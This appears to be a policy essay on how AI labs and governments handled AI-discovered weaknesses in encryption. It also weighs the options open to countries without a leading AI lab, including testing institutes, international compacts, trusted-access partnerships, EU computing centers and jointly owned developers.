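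The labs did the most important things well. They told the government before the public, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. The public messages were much worse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces them day by day. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on a form of post-quantum encryption. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to quickly adopt post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies backed the call, while the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain until Saturday that the weaknesses behind Wednesday's warning were unrelated to Monday's research.

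In between, people guessed at what the findings meant. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in posts collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption, was affected. The Financial Times later reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin had already plunged. The joint statement would have been more useful three days earlier, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, thought it strongly suggested that no collapse of encryption was imminent.

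A standing body could have prevented much of this confusion by preparing one statement with the labs and asking Anthropic to explain Monday's paper in light of what was coming on Wednesday. It could also have compared the two discoveries as soon as the second report arrived. The labs have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, though either answer should affect how quickly everyone else moves. If the weaknesses are the same, a foreign lab with a similar model might soon find them too. If they are different, there are probably more to find.

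Such a body would also need a rule about whom to tell next. Cloudflare got a briefing, but a company that makes software for small hospitals had no obvious way to ask for one. A written rule is more important because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It warned the public this time, but another time it might keep a weakness secret and use it. A statute could require officials to tell defenders about a weakness within a fixed period unless a named person approved a delay.

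Neither of the government's new coordinating bodies was a good fit. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and the labs' joint statement doesn't mention it. Trump announced the other, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA, which has the closest ties to hospitals and utilities, was missing from the task force. The task force's chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, issued a statement on the same day as the labs.

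The repair itself would have been slow under any institution. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and most organizations have fewer engineers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and argues that readiness should be judged by whether an organization can replace any algorithm quickly. A central body would also create a new risk, because its files would be among the most valuable a spy could steal.

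### Governments without a leading lab

Washington briefed Britain's cyber agency on the weaknesses, but most governments probably learned of them from the news. Countries without a leading lab are usually in this position. They may get good access to frontier AI, but an American company or the American government can often take it away, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

| Arrangement | Status | Money | What it offers | Who could end it |
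|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body, founded in 2023 | About $80 million a year | Expert testing, sometimes before release | Labs could stop supplying models |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed November 30, 2026 | None announced | Shared international principles | Any country could ignore it |
| OpenAI's trusted access partnerships | Began around June 2026 | Not stated | Use of restricted models for defense | OpenAI or Washington |
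| EU gigafactories | Seven planned | About €30 billion | Computing power on European soil | Chip suppliers could refuse upgrades |
| Oxford blueprint | Proposal | None committed | A jointly owned frontier developer | Its members |

In July, OpenAI listed eight countries with access to its models for cyber defense: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands. EU institutions, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, also have access. OpenAI has also offered GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, to selected allied groups working on public health and biodefense. These partnerships could protect a lot of people, and they took weeks rather than years to set up. But they give governments no say over how OpenAI builds its next model or when it withdraws a current one. Partners should at least ask for several months' notice before they lose access.

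Britain has more influence because labs find its institute useful, as its work on Fable 5 and its July hacking tests showed. The institute can't compel a lab to hand over a model. Labs cooperate partly because few other bodies can test models as well, so its influence depends on keeping very good staff. Google DeepMind's headquarters is in London, which gives Parliament another way to apply pressure, though the lab's owner is American.

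Under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Britain will pursue the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China are both in the G20, so a text that every member accepts may be vague. The most valuable part could be a common form for reporting incidents, which would let governments compare incidents across countries.

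The EU's gigafactories are large computing centers. Seven of them would cost €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion each. The total is about a twentieth of what the big American cloud companies planned to spend on AI data centers in 2026. That won't put Europe at the frontier, but it could let European agencies run open models and test others without renting American machines. The best chips would still come from American designers, and the US government can restrict their export.

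The EU already has a stronger tool in its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. A lab can escape this only by giving up a market of about 450 million people. The Dutch government has a different kind of leverage because it can block exports by ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines every producer of leading AI chips needs. Cutting off those exports would be drastic and would also hurt ASML and friendly countries, but no AI lab could prevent it.

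The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint would give its members the most independence. Middle-sized powers would pool money, computing power and researchers to develop advanced AI together, so no single foreign company could cut off their access. Unlike Belfield's partnership, it would not need the United States at its center, but it would take the longest. Airbus, the best-known European example of this approach, began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. AI developers don't have 33 years to catch up, and the partners would have to agree on sites, staff and safety rules before training anything.

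A government that can't wait could ask for an arrangement like the one the Pentagon had with Anthropic, under which the company could not alter or shut down a version of Claude after delivering it. An allied government would need secure computers, its own engineers and probably an American export license. Its copy would be out of date within months but would keep working through a dispute.
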